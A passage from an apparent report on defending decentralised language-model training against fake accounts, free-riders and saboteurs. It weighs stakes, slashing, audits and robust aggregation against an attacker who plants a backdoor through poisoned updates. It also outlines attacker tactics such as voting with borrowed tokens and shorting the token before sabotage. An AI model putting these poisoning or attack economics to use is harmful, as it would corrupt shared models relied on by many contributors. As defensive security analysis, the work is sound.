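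Akbari Nodehi and colleagues prove that adding fake accounts changes neither side's result at equilibrium, where the collector has chosen the best η and the attacker has made the best response. This is stronger Sybil resistance than a median can offer. In a 2026 revision, they extend the analysis to more honest participants and find that adding them doesn't always help the collector.

The result depends on the attacker wanting the collector to accept the reports. Someone who only wants to stop the system can send 1,000 every time, and the collector will reject everything. In a tutorial also called *Game of Coding*, Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026) acknowledge that such an attacker can prevent any output. They consider self-interested attackers more realistic because decentralised networks pay for accepted contributions and sometimes penalise rejected ones.

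A saboteur who plants a backdoor wants the network to accept the update, so the model fits in that respect. The method stops the error from growing with the number of fakes, but it doesn't prevent error altogether. In the example, the attacker moves the estimate by 0.8 with a single account, and in a training run such errors can add up over thousands of rounds. The proof covers only the size of the error in a single estimate, which gives little indication of whether that error could carry a backdoor. The proof also needs a firm limit on honest errors, which is hard to set when contributors train on different text.

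### How far cost can be trusted

A modest stake does much to deter free-riding. One round of Covenant-72B needs between $8.50 and $17 of rented hardware at the assumed prices. If a free-rider saves all of this rent, is paid an amount equal to it, and faces audits that catch 5% of false work, the first deterrence condition requires a stake of only $160 to $320. Most people who can rent eight B200s can afford that. Payment rules also fit free-riders better than other attackers, because free-riders only want the money.

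The same reasoning is much weaker for sabotage. Budish and colleagues list hackers, designers of competing protocols and unfriendly states among those who might attack an open blockchain. Such attackers can rationally accept a loss inside the network for a larger gain outside it. They could also bet against the network's token before attacking, so that a fall in its price would make them money instead of deterring them.

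If a network counts stake as votes but never confiscates it, an attacker can vote with borrowed tokens at little cost. Borrowing $1 million of tokens for a day at 10% a year costs about $274 in interest. A fall in the token's price wouldn't hurt the attacker, who owes tokens rather than dollars. Confiscating stake, known as slashing, makes the attack expensive if the lender demands enough collateral, because the attacker still has to repay the confiscated tokens. Without enough collateral, the attacker can default and leave the lender with the loss.

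The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that one place in a run may be enough to plant a backdoor, and an attacker who needs only one place does not have to pay for a majority. A place costs at most $17 in rent for one round and less than $100,000, before rewards, for the entire run.

Raising the price until it deters such an attacker would exclude most honest contributors. A $190,000 stake is a serious obstacle even for a company with a few GPU servers, and it rules out a student with one graphics card. The attacker may have more money than either. Probation by work, as in BTARD, is fairer to people who have hardware but little cash, though it still favours whoever has the most machines.

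The table separates what a network gets from cost alone from what it can achieve only with other defences.

| Guarantee | Does cost provide it alone? | What else the network needs |
|---|---|---|
| No operator has unlimited accounts | Yes, up to the operator's budget | Nothing |
| Free-riding loses money | No | Reliable audits and a stake the network can confiscate |
| No attacker holds a majority | Only if every attacker's budget is too small | A way to stop one machine's work from counting for several accounts |
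| A minority can't push the average far | No | Robust aggregation that keeps track of accounts |
| Contributors can't swap in poisoned text | No | Frequent audits, fixed data and a stake larger than the saboteur's expected gain |
| The model has no backdoor | No | Clean agreed data and a way to detect harmful updates that pass an audit |

Robust aggregation and audits also depend on a cost of entry, because neither works for long when accounts are free. Once entry is expensive enough to keep attackers in a minority, raising the price further does little against a backdoor. A network with a fixed budget would probably gain more by spending the money on extra audits. If a saboteur stands to gain $10,000, for example, raising the chance of detection from 5% to 20% cuts the required stake from $190,000 to $40,000.
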